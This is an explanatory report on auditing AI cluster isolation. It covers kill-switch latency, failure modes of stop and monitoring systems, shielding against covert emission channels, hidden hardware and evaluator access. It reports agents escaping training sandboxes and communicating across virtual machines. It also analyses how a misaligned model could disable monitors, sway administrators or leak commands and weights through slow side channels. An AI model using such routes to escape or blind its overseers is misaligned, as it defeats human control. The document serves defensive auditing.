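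Stored permissions cause a delay of up to 35 seconds, which is long for a model. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, one copy can write 350 to 3,500 tokens in that time, and a training job may run thousands of copies. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. In September the manual stop took about two and a half hours, and 35 seconds is 0.4% of that, so the bigger gain comes from deciding sooner. OpenAI has taken people out of the decision in one case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Even then, the stop has to wait until the reviewer checks, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving toward checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier training.

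Control Room fails closed even if someone has disabled it on purpose. As of the November 9 announcement, this applied to all research jobs using frontier models, and OpenAI expected to cover the other research jobs within days. Diario TI describes this rule only for Control Room itself and doesn't indicate that a job also stops when its monitor stops reporting.

Stopping a job also leaves part of it running. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a sequence in which the model's output ends but the researchers' code continues after Control Room marks the job as stopped. If an agent has already started a program in its sandbox, refusing the agent more tokens will not end that program, so staff need another way to shut down the sandbox.

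Every step in this chain is software:

| Part | What it does | What it shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job code | Obtains the ID and attaches it to requests | Researchers write and change it |
| Inference engine | Asks for permission and enforces the answer | Runs the model, often for several jobs |
| Permission cache | Stores recent answers | Serves the ordinary flow of requests |
| Control Room service | Records which jobs may continue | One service for all research jobs |
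| Monitors | Request a stop | Include AI models, which may have the same weaknesses as the model they watch |

AI agents carry out some of OpenAI's sweeps for engines running without Control Room or with its check disabled. The agents need to see the whole cluster to find these engines, so an inspector should add the agents' accounts to the list of things that models in training must not reach.

Diario TI's account mentions no separate wiring, power supply or hardware switch for Control Room. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that kill switches have to be built into hardware, because safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that someone can cut the power. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he wanted these switches in AI clusters, along with sensors that detect abnormal behavior.

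### Physical cut-offs

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes the most detailed design of this kind. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and controls what each one can reach. It normally shares a processor with the programs it supervises, and this sharing can leak information between them. Guillotine would run the hypervisor and those programs on separate processor cores with separate memory.

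The hypervisor's cores have private wires to the model's cores, which let them pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, or cut their power. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network, a disk or even a GPU, the model writes a request to a small shared area of memory, and a hypervisor core inspects the request before carrying it out. That shared area is the main remaining opening, so Mickens and colleagues want mathematical proof that the hypervisor's code handles it correctly.

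A separate console, an administrator's machine with its own connection to the hypervisor cores, controls six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens | What an inspector can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The model communicates through the hypervisor | Whether any traffic bypasses the hypervisor |
| Probation | The console restricts inputs and outputs or adds logging | The restrictions, one by one |
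| Severed | The model loses all outside communication, but its cores keep power so staff can examine them | Whether any message gets out |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and network and power cables physically disconnect | The whole sequence, including reconnection |
| Decapitation | The equipment damages the cables, so staff must replace them | The mechanism, on spare cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware | Only the condition of the equipment |

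The console and the hypervisor cores regularly exchange heartbeat signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. The hypervisor can move to a stricter level on its own but never to a looser one. Five of the console's seven administrators must agree to move to a looser level, while three can order a stricter one.

The voting thresholds protect well against a model that tries to persuade administrators. It would have to win over five of them to get its restrictions lifted. It would also need five to block a manual restriction, since any three of the others could still impose one. It would need only three to cause a false halt.

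Mickens and colleagues offer a design without a prototype or measurements, and it needs processors that nobody makes. They intended it for finished models that answer requests, whereas OpenAI's September failure happened during training. Passing every GPU request through a hypervisor core might also slow a large model badly.

A developer could adopt the separate console, the heartbeat and the physical disconnection without new chips. Baseboard management controllers can already cut a server's power, but they depend on the management network, which an intruder may also have reached. A simpler option is to run a dedicated pair of wires from a guarded button to the circuit breaker that feeds a row of racks. This uses no software, and an inspector can trace the wires by hand.

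The effect of cutting a shutdown button's wire depends on which accessory trips the breaker. A shunt trip, which is common, opens the breaker when it receives current, so cutting its wire disables the button without anyone noticing. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when it loses current, so cutting its wire shuts down the racks. The two accessories may look almost identical on a drawing.

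The breaker also has to be between the batteries and the servers, or backup power will keep the model running. Some racks contain their own batteries, which staff have to disconnect separately. Cutting the power erases the servers' working memory, including evidence of what the model was doing, so it makes sense to disconnect the network first, examine the machines if time allows, and then cut the power.

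### Tests of independence

An inspector can test most of these claims by breaking things on purpose while a harmless job runs.

| What the inspector does | Result that supports the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Unplugs the link that carries data to the monitor | Output stops within the time the owner has stated |
| Freezes the monitor's software but leaves its cable connected | The same |
| Cuts the link between the monitor and the stop service | The same |
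| Cuts the link between the inference engines and Control Room | Output stops within 35 seconds |
| Disconnects the console or its button | The affected machines go offline |

Owners are most likely to forget the test that freezes the monitor. A frozen computer can keep its network connection open for some time, so a stop system that checks only the connection won't detect the freeze. If output continues after any of these steps, that part fails open, and the owner should have to explain why.

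The permission cache exists to handle heavy traffic, so testing a stop order on an idle cluster proves little. The inspector should choose a busy hour and a job that uses several models on several engines, send the order, and record when the last token leaves each engine. A network tap measures these times better than Control Room's log, which shows when the service refused the job but not when the engines stopped.

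An engine checks for permission before it fulfills a request. At least one trial should begin just after an engine has started a very long answer, to test whether it also halts a request already under way, as OpenAI's 35-second maximum implies. In another trial, a small program in the sandbox should write the time to a file every second, to show how long the job's other activity continues.

One fast stop doesn't establish the longest time a stop can take. If an inspector stops 59 randomly chosen jobs and all of them halt within the time limit, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of stops would exceed it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results on how the kill switch performs under different conditions.

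These trials don't measure the time before the order. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a useful method for doing so. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its newer monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. An inspector could do the same with recordings that the monitor's designers have never seen, and measure the time from the first forbidden action to the last token. The staff on duty should not know the test date in advance, since their hesitation was part of the delay in September.

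The inspector lists everything that the model's machines, the monitor and the stop system each need in order to run, then looks for entries that appear on more than one list.

| Shared item | Why it matters | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials and login services | One stolen password opens both sides | Try each side's accounts on the other side |
| Power feeds | One tripped breaker can silence the monitor | Switch off each feed in turn during maintenance |
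| Network switches | Whoever controls the switch can drop alarms or stop orders | Trace the cables, including the management network |
| Administrators | One person, or someone impersonating them, can change both sides | Compare the permission lists by name |
| Update systems | One bad update can disable both sides | Ask who can install software on each |
| Alerting services | Staff may never receive the page | Send a real page with the usual service switched off |

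Owners don't always know about these overlaps. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a July 2025 outage that began with a faulty code change to a cluster of control machines. The cluster mainly managed low-priority work, but also some of the computing that served customers. The outage degraded one model's service for about 20 minutes and raised error rates in ChatGPT's search feature for about 35 minutes. A list of dependencies based on each cluster's stated purpose would have missed the overlap.

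A shared component need not disqualify the system. The nuclear industry's Criterion 24 allows protection and control to share a component if what remains can still do the safety job. The equivalent test here is to switch off the shared component and see whether the model halts. The monitor's record should also survive, so the monitor must keep running when the model's racks lose power.

### Attacks on the stop system, and false halts

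One objection is that a service that can halt every job creates a new danger, because it is an attractive target. The attackers behind the Triton malware targeted a shutdown system. Failing closed makes disruption even easier, because an attacker only has to knock Control Room offline to halt OpenAI's frontier research.

The harm an intruder can do by taking over the stop system depends on what that system can do. If it can only refuse permission, the intruder can waste computing time. If it can also log in to the engines, change their settings or install software, it gives the intruder a route to every model in the cluster, and the objection is strong. A narrow stop system is therefore better than a versatile one. The ability to grant permission needs the strongest protection against forgery.

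False halts waste fairly little computing time, at least in research. Halting the whole cluster for an hour every week would take 0.6% of its time, far less than the roughly 20% overhead that OpenAI already accepts for monitoring. The actual loss would be larger, because a large training run has to restart from its last saved state and may lose hours of work. Stopping one job instead of the whole cluster reduces the loss.

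Failing closed is harder when serving customers, because a fault in the permission service would cause an outage for everyone, much like the one in July 2025. An operator could limit the damage by switching customers to an older, well-tested model while the newer one is halted.

It also helps if a halt is easy to undo. For a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm then does little harm, but the decision is left to the person with the most reason to continue. Guillotine goes to the other extreme and requires five votes to undo a halt. A training run probably needs something in between, such as approval from someone outside the research team.

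The worst effect of frequent false halts is that staff will look for ways around the system. OpenAI's sweeps for engines with the check disabled should catch some of these workarounds. An inspector also needs the number of stops, the share that turned out to be false, and how long each job took to resume. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. A record with no stops might mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody has tried the switch.

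## Radio, stray emissions and hidden hardware

Even if inspectors trace every cable, data may still have other ways in or out. Computers give off weak radio waves, sound and heat, and the power wiring, pipes and metal around them can carry signals too. Someone may also have hidden a radio or a spare fiber that inspectors missed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider wired connections relatively easy to block and other signals much harder. They are unsure how anyone could reliably verify that a facility is air-gapped.

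The right verification methods depend on what the owner wants. An owner who wants to keep secrets inside will build good shielding and test it honestly, but one trying to get around agreed limits on what its cluster may do would prefer shielding with a gap.

### What an honest owner has to block

In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck publicly showed that someone outside a building could pick up the radio waves from a computer screen and reconstruct the picture. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew this, and its code name for the subject, TEMPEST, is still the usual term for protection against such emissions.

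Software can also signal on purpose through the emissions of an ordinary computer. MIRI's May 2026 proposal for suppressing side channels lists rates researchers have reached with standard parts: 300,000 bits per second by radio at very short range, 100,000 through a 15-centimeter concrete wall, and about 1,000 through power wiring. A model that controlled a server might reach similar rates, but it would need a receiver nearby. The radio signal carried only about 3 meters from a computer in an ordinary metal case. An honest owner can therefore do a lot to prevent this by keeping phones, radios and strangers' equipment out of the data hall.

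Shielding a room does not stop two programs on the same machine from communicating. In OpenAI's tests, agents sharing a machine exchanged information between virtual machines. The monitor and the model therefore need different servers.

### Rooms built to hold secrets

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the main US rules for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets. An accrediting official has to approve each room before staff may bring secrets into it. Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of the SL5 draft on a subset of these rules.

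The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier. In a data center, the walls must extend above the ceiling tiles and below the raised floor, or someone could pass a cable over or under them. Ducts, power lines and sprinkler pipes may pass through only if the barrier stays intact around them. The barrier must also muffle sound. The rooms may have windows only where safety codes require them, and those windows must not open and must be shielded against radio and light.

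Alarm sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a container, so an AI hall would presumably need the 5-minute response. In the SL5 draft, people enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following them in.

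Cables that leave the protected area need a protected distribution system, meaning a hardened conduit or a carrier with an alarm. The rules for these systems are in the government instruction CNSSI 7003. A weight enclave is the subnetwork that holds the most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues require a protected distribution system for all traffic that leaves the protected area from a weight enclave, even if the traffic is encrypted. An inspector can walk along a dedicated conduit and look for joints, which is much harder with one cable in a crowded tray.

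US practice also separates equipment by the sensitivity of what it handles. "Red" equipment processes unencrypted secrets, and "black" equipment carries only encrypted or harmless data. If their wires run side by side, a red signal can leak into a black wire and leave the building, so the distance between cables matters, as it does in a nuclear plant. Thiergart and colleagues apply the terms to whole areas. Anything with a network path to the protected models must be in a Red Zone, and a Black Zone contains nothing with such a path. Both zones can be in the same building.

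| US document | Subject | What the SL5 draft takes from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICD 705 and its technical standard, ICS 705-1 | Construction, alarms and entry control | A subset, for every area with access to the secured network |
| TEMPEST/1-92 | Stray emissions | Radio shielding around the area, conditioned power, and no wireless devices |
| CNSSI 7003 | Cable routes | Protected conduits for weight enclave traffic that leaves the area |
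| NSA 94-106 | Performance of shielded enclosures | Shielded racks for enclave machines that process the protected models |

The parts of ICD 705 that an AI company needs depend on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues would choose one subset for a company worried only about theft of models and encryption keys, and a different one for a company also worried about sabotage, stolen research ideas or AI systems acting on their own. They think this level of security may need an updated directive with additions for AI data centers. They also mention that advanced models might send signals through a machine's emissions, but they leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to a later draft.

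### Measuring the shielding

To measure shielding, an inspector places a transmitter on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other, then compares the reading with one taken at the same distance without the shield. The difference is the attenuation, measured in decibels (dB), and each 10 dB is a tenfold reduction in the signal's power. NSA 94-106 calls for 100 dB at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so at most one ten-billionth of the power may get through.

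Radio signals usually leak through door seals, seams, vents and cable openings rather than through the metal shielding itself. By MIRI's figures, a millimeter of steel would in theory absorb more than 1,000 dB of an 800-megahertz signal. The inspector should measure at each seal, seam and opening with the doors shut and the equipment running. The test needs repeating because a door seal damaged during a repair can let signals leak again.

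Shielding AI racks to 100 dB is difficult because their thick power cables, extensive cooling and many optical links all require openings in the enclosure. MIRI expects that meeting the standard would take complex engineering, and it proposes a cheaper enclosure combined with other defenses.

Shielding is weaker against low-frequency magnetic signals than against radio. Researchers have used such signals to send 40 bits per second out of a metal enclosure designed to block radio. An ordinary eavesdropper would get little data at that rate, but it is enough for a short message.

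### An owner who may cheat

The recording gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for rival states works only if data has no other way out of the building. MIRI's proposal tries to meet that condition in an existing data center owned by a capable state. The verifier would install equipment and send inspectors.

MIRI assumes a "covert adversary", an owner who has agreed to monitoring and will exploit a gap only if the risk of discovery is low. The verifier can keep adding layers of verification and needs to catch the owner only once, whereas in computer security it is usually the defender who may lose everything through one mistake. The assumption fails if the owner doesn't mind being caught, for example because it plans to leave the agreement anyway.

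The proposal rests on a result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the most bits per second that a channel can carry, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is signal power divided by noise power. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier must keep the signal about 62 dB weaker than the noise, or less than a millionth of the noise's power.

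Shielding weakens a signal, broadcasting random noise masks it, and the two effects add up. If the noise is already 22 dB stronger than the signal, an enclosure that weakens the signal by another 40 dB is enough. The owner can't simply transmit a stronger signal, because the verifier also installs sensors to detect it. These sensors can listen during brief pauses in the noise, or subtract the noise, which the verifier knows.

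MIRI's example encloses a unit of eight racks with 576 accelerators.

| Path | Rate without defenses, in bits per second | Main defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio | 300,000 at very short range, from standard parts | Sheet-metal enclosure, metal between racks, noise and sensors |
| Power wiring | Several million, with special hardware | Filters, plus added noise on the cable |
| Sound in air | 180,000 at 6 meters, with special hardware | The same metal sheets, and bends in every opening |
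| Vibration in metal | 17 million through 6 centimeters of steel, with special hardware | Air between racks and soft mounts underneath |
| Cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (MIRI's estimate) | The water falls through open air in a transparent tank |
| Hidden optical fiber | Billions, as in any modern fiber link | Inspection, and converters that stop the owner's light at the boundary |

A water tank breaks the column of liquid that would carry a signal. Its clear walls would also reveal a cable hidden in the pipe. On fiber links, the verifier's equipment receives the light, turns it into an electrical signal and sends fresh light onward. This blocks anything the owner has hidden in the color or timing of its light. A unit that only answers requests needs a handful of these converters, but one used for large training runs needs hundreds. MIRI also suggests putting a tempered glass plate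 under each rack, which shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

Power wiring is the hardest of these to deal with. Filters block high frequencies well, but blocking frequencies close to the power supply's own would waste a lot of power. MIRI calculates that the frequencies commercial filters leave open could carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second on each cable, or 640,000 to 4.3 million per unit with 64 power cables. Filters alone miss the target by a factor of a hundred or more. MIRI expects that adding noise would reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would leak 3,200 bits per second.

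MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes the cost of guards and inspections. The design came from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that states would want to build a prototype and attack it first. MIRI does not settle whether the noise transmitters would be legal.

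### How much leakage is tolerable

MIRI keeps the cost this low by accepting a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because it considers such a slow channel useless for the violations that matter most. Whether that is right depends on the violation. The times below assume 5,000 bits per second and a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

| What the owner or an intruder wants to send | Size | Time |
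| --- | --- | --- |
| One uncompressed exchange of training corrections between units | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| The whole model | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| A one-page answer | 3,000 characters | 5 seconds |
| A short command | 100 characters | 0.16 seconds |

**Distributed training.** The argument is strong here because training one model across several units normally takes thousands of these exchanges. But as with fixed pods, better training methods could weaken the limit. If a future method made each exchange 10,000 times smaller, each would take about three hours, and a run with 1,000 exchanges would take about four months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors limits on the links between groups of chips, but counts progress in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. Harack and colleagues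 deliberately make the worst-case assumption that training spread over many sites will lose little efficiency.

Training inside a single unit escapes the limit, as it does with pods, so the verifier has to detect it in other ways.

**Covert inference.** This part of the argument holds only if the owner splits one large model between two units, which must then exchange the model's intermediate results. At 20,000 bytes per token, each token would take 32 seconds, which is too slow to be useful. But if the whole model fits inside one unit, as it usually would, only the text has to leave. At 17 bits per token, the leak could carry nearly 300 tokens a second, or about 25 million a day. That is far too little to run a secret commercial service, but enough for a weapons program that wants a few good answers, because the model can do all its reasoning inside the unit and send out one page.

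MIRI suggests wiping the machines' memory at regular intervals, which helps if the agreement forbids the model itself. After a wipe, the owner would have to reload the forbidden model over the slow channel, which could deliver about 380 megabytes in a week, roughly half a percent of the model's 70 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues describe a test that could check a wipe, in which the verifier sends in enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for it back. A machine that returns all of it had no room for anything else, unless the server contains an undeclared drive. Wiping also doesn't prevent forbidden uses of a permitted model, because the owner may reload that model openly.

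**Theft or smuggling of a model.** The argument holds for one unit, and more easily for a larger model. But a big site has hundreds of units. If 300 of them each leaked a different part of the same 70-gigabyte model at 5,000 bits per second, the whole model would be out in a little over four days. The limit, like the cap on outbound data, therefore has to cover the whole building, so the building needs its own outer barrier.

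The argument that a channel is too slow to matter fails for short commands, as it does for rate limits. Even at 5 bits per second, the slowest of the magnetic demonstrations in MIRI's survey, a 100-character message takes less than three minutes. MIRI leaves magnetic signals out of its design because they are so slow, which is reasonable for detecting large undeclared workloads. Applying the same tolerance to the claim that a model can't reach its controls would be a mistake.

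A hidden channel that carries only short messages adds little for a model that serves the public, because the model already receives and sends short messages all day. It matters more for an offline training cluster. Something inside the cluster has to pick up the incoming signal and something has to pass it to the model, and an honest owner can look for both. Stop and monitoring systems should accept only signed orders that arrive over the declared link, so that they ignore stray signals.

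### Finding hidden hardware

A small leak is tolerable only if the owner hasn't installed a faster channel, so inspectors must examine the equipment itself. MIRI describes several depths of inspection. Inspectors can check most units from the outside, for example by measuring how much of a test signal gets through the enclosure. Opening a server interrupts its work but can expose an undeclared drive or radio. X-rays can show differences from a known good part. Thiergart and colleagues also call for X-rays, along with material analysis and electrical tests, before critical hardware enters use and periodically afterward. Finally, inspectors can take away a sample of machines and destroy them in the search.

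Hidden circuits inside a chip are harder to find. Baker and colleagues discuss removing a chip's layers one by one and scanning each with an electron microscope, to compare the chip with its claimed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they suggest scanning several copies at once, or only the parts that handle security. The method destroys the chips and requires the designer to disclose the design, which may itself contain a backdoor.

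Taking ten racks apart would cost about $40 million at MIRI's price of $4 million each. The chance of finding an altered rack depends on how many the owner had to alter. At a site with 300 units, or 2,400 racks, smuggling a model out through every unit means altering at least 300 racks. Ten racks chosen at random would then have a 74% chance of including an altered one. If the owner altered only one rack to send short messages, the chance falls to 0.4%. Like random cable checks, teardowns can deter large-scale cheating but not a single hidden transmitter. MIRI also says it doesn't know whether a thorough search would find hardware that was hidden with a large budget.

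Buildings are harder to check than servers because every building is different and nobody can X-ray a whole one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, visits facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. They rate this as a supplement because a determined owner might get around it. Inspectors can't observe the construction of a data center that already exists, which is a disadvantage of retrofitting.

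### Looking without learning secrets

A compliant data center owner may still have many secrets to protect from a rival's inspectors. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about simple visits. An inspector walking through a data center can see what they came to check, which is the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected, but not the models or data. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted more sensitive visits under the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles.

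Arms control negotiators made inspection visits tolerable by limiting what inspectors could observe. Inspectors might weigh an object or measure its outside instead of looking at it, or the host might cover it. These limits take time to negotiate. The verification protocol for the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons ran to 500 pages. Harack and colleagues expect AI hardware to need its own versions of these measures, which states would have to develop before or during the negotiations.

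**Escorts.** Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with the host's representatives beside them, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI. The SL5 draft would already require a continuous escort in a Red Zone for anyone without the highest internal clearance, including vendors, and staff would have to log what the visitor does. But an escort can steer an inspector away from a violation, so the inspector has to keep the right to choose which rack to open.

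Some checks need a computer that reads the owner's secret data, and neither the owner nor the verifier wants the other to control it. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers in an inner room, and someone the owner trusts runs the room around it. That person blocks wired and radio signals, with a metal cage if necessary, and checks that nobody leaves with an unauthorized storage device. The owner's side also supervises the operators to make sure the screens show only what both sides agreed to. The verifier can then trust the result, and the owner can limit what information leaves. A bribed guard could still break the arrangement, but the owner runs that risk in its own data centers too.

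**Equipment that both sides accept.** The verifier's sensors are a threat to the owner because they could be used for spying. For example, a sensitive antenna inside a shielded enclosure could pick up signals from the racks. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an accelerator even when it encrypts its work, while totals over longer periods are much safer.

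Baker and colleagues propose that the owner and the verifier use the same simple, published designs. The owner would scan the devices, take apart a random sample, oversee their manufacture and limit what they can transmit. The verifier would rely on suppliers it trusts and on tamper-evident seals. This approach suits cables, splitters and simple sensors better than processors. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals can agree to physical inspection but will probably never agree on a chip that both trust.

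MIRI's plan conflicts with this openness in one respect. It would deter cheating partly by keeping the sensors' sensitivity secret from the owner, but an owner who is allowed to take a sensor apart can measure it. A possible compromise is to let the owner examine everything that determines what a device can send out, while the verifier keeps secret when it listens and what signal level it treats as suspicious. Baker and colleagues also lean toward publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

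Software could replace some human inspection. An article in Lawfare points out that people notice and remember more than their task requires, whereas both sides can inspect a program to confirm that it reports only the agreed result. This works well for checking a model or its records but less well for finding a transmitter behind a panel, and the program still has to run on a computer both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet.

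### Keeping AI sites away from sensitive ones

Harack and colleagues recommend that states start keeping AI data centers away from sites too secret for inspectors to approach, such as those that hold or produce advanced weapons. Inspectors may learn little from seeing an AI data center, but a state can't let them onto a missile base to visit one. If states put both on the same site now and later sign an agreement, they will have to refuse inspections or quickly move one of the facilities.

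The argument also applies to ordinary computing, for a different reason. Radio and sound weaken quickly with distance, so a hidden receiver works best just outside the enclosure. If another company's servers occupy the next room, an inspector can't easily rule out a receiver among them, and searching the servers would intrude on customers who never agreed to a search. An empty strip around the AI hall, which guards and cameras can watch, removes the problem cheaply if the owner plans it before construction.

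Some states will probably want AI hardware on military bases, because the guards are already there or the military is the main user. Housing it in separate buildings with their own entrances, power feeds and cable routes would at least let inspectors reach the AI hall without passing anything else on the base.

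## Who inspects AI facilities, and against what standard

An inspector needs the right to enter a data center and a standard to judge it against. No US federal law specifically governs the most capable AI models, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, so developers mostly decide who may inspect their facilities. Auditors can currently use a draft standard, several older standards not written for AI, and the company's own promises.

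### The SL5 draft

Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, which defined five levels of security for model weights. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of anything public.

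The Security Level 5 Task Force began work in March 2025. It wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. Six people wrote its draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, with help from a technical group of about 100 that included security engineers from leading AI developers. They thank the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and two people from Irregular, the testing company whose supposedly offline environment was connected to the internet. The people thanked don't necessarily endorse the draft, which binds no company.

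The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the main US catalog of security controls, and lists only what an owner must add to the catalog or tighten. Companies that already follow the catalog can therefore see what is new, but an auditor can't use the draft alone. SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security rules, such as those the US Defense Department applies to cloud services holding secret data. The task force has not yet mapped those rules onto its own, so an owner could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5.

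Thiergart and colleagues began with the requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings, chips and staff vetting. Some of the required chips don't exist yet. Their draft calls for accelerators that protect a model even when an attacker controls the server around them or has physical access. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers' commercial security promises exclude physical attacks. An auditor who applied the draft strictly today would probably fail any cluster built on these chips, whatever its owner had done to secure it.

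Open questions include whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has poisoned. For now, the draft calls for owners to hold outside data in a staging area until software and human reviewers have checked it. People can read only a small part of it, since a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person roughly 250,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The reviewers would have to rely on samples and whatever the software flags.

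For isolation, the most important gap in version 0.1 of the draft is the lack of measures specific to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The draft treats these models as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues reason that defenses against states overlap substantially with defenses against misaligned models. This is a good argument for the outer boundary, since a thief and an escaping model both need a way out. It is weaker for the inner boundary, because a thief can take the weights without touching the monitor or the stop service, whereas a misaligned model has a reason to disable both. An auditor checking the inner boundary has to borrow criteria from elsewhere, such as the nuclear rule on equipment shared by protection and control systems.

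### What older standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) a month before the SL5 draft. The report compares the way AI training clusters work with widely used security standards, including the NIST catalog and two common bases for company audits, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It covers only data centers where one owner trains its own models, and does not address the further problems raised by rented clusters and by serving models to customers.

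The paper concludes that the standards work well for the environments they were designed for, which did not include AI training. The six main gaps it identifies in the standards all affect an isolation audit.

| Gap in the standards | Consequence for an isolation audit |
| --- | --- |
| Traffic inside the cluster | The standards concentrate on the outer edge, and the links between accelerators have no point where a guard could inspect traffic |
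| Management network | One compromise can spread across the whole cluster |
| Chips and firmware | Buyers depend on a few suppliers and have little power to demand evidence |
| Saved copies of a model during training | Each copy is a complete, portable model, but the standards don't cover the systems that store it well enough |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping the cluster wastes expensive computing time |
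| Stray emissions and building controls | The standards rarely ask for enough protection outside classified sites |

A company could pass a SOC 2 audit without anyone having traced its management network. The foundation recommends putting that network in the most sensitive class, isolating it and monitoring it where possible. Like the SL5 task force, it would start from the NIST catalog and write additions for AI, because writing a new standard would take longer.

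### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design, and that METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

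Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses on the restrictions.

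| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR itself proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of finished models | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
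| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters for judging the stop system because the reviewer responded to the September 20 alert on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

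The rules on what Apollo can publish would especially hamper a physical inspection. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a forgotten fiber in a switch room, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or would have to find the fiber itself. It has no evident reason under its agreement to be in that room. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

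None of the published scopes mentions cables, management networks or the independence of the stop service. METR's review of monitoring at OpenAI comes closest, because it could reveal activity that the monitors miss. The Anthropic assessment listed on METR's website concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Employee-level access may not help much, since employees can't necessarily enter a data center that another company owns.

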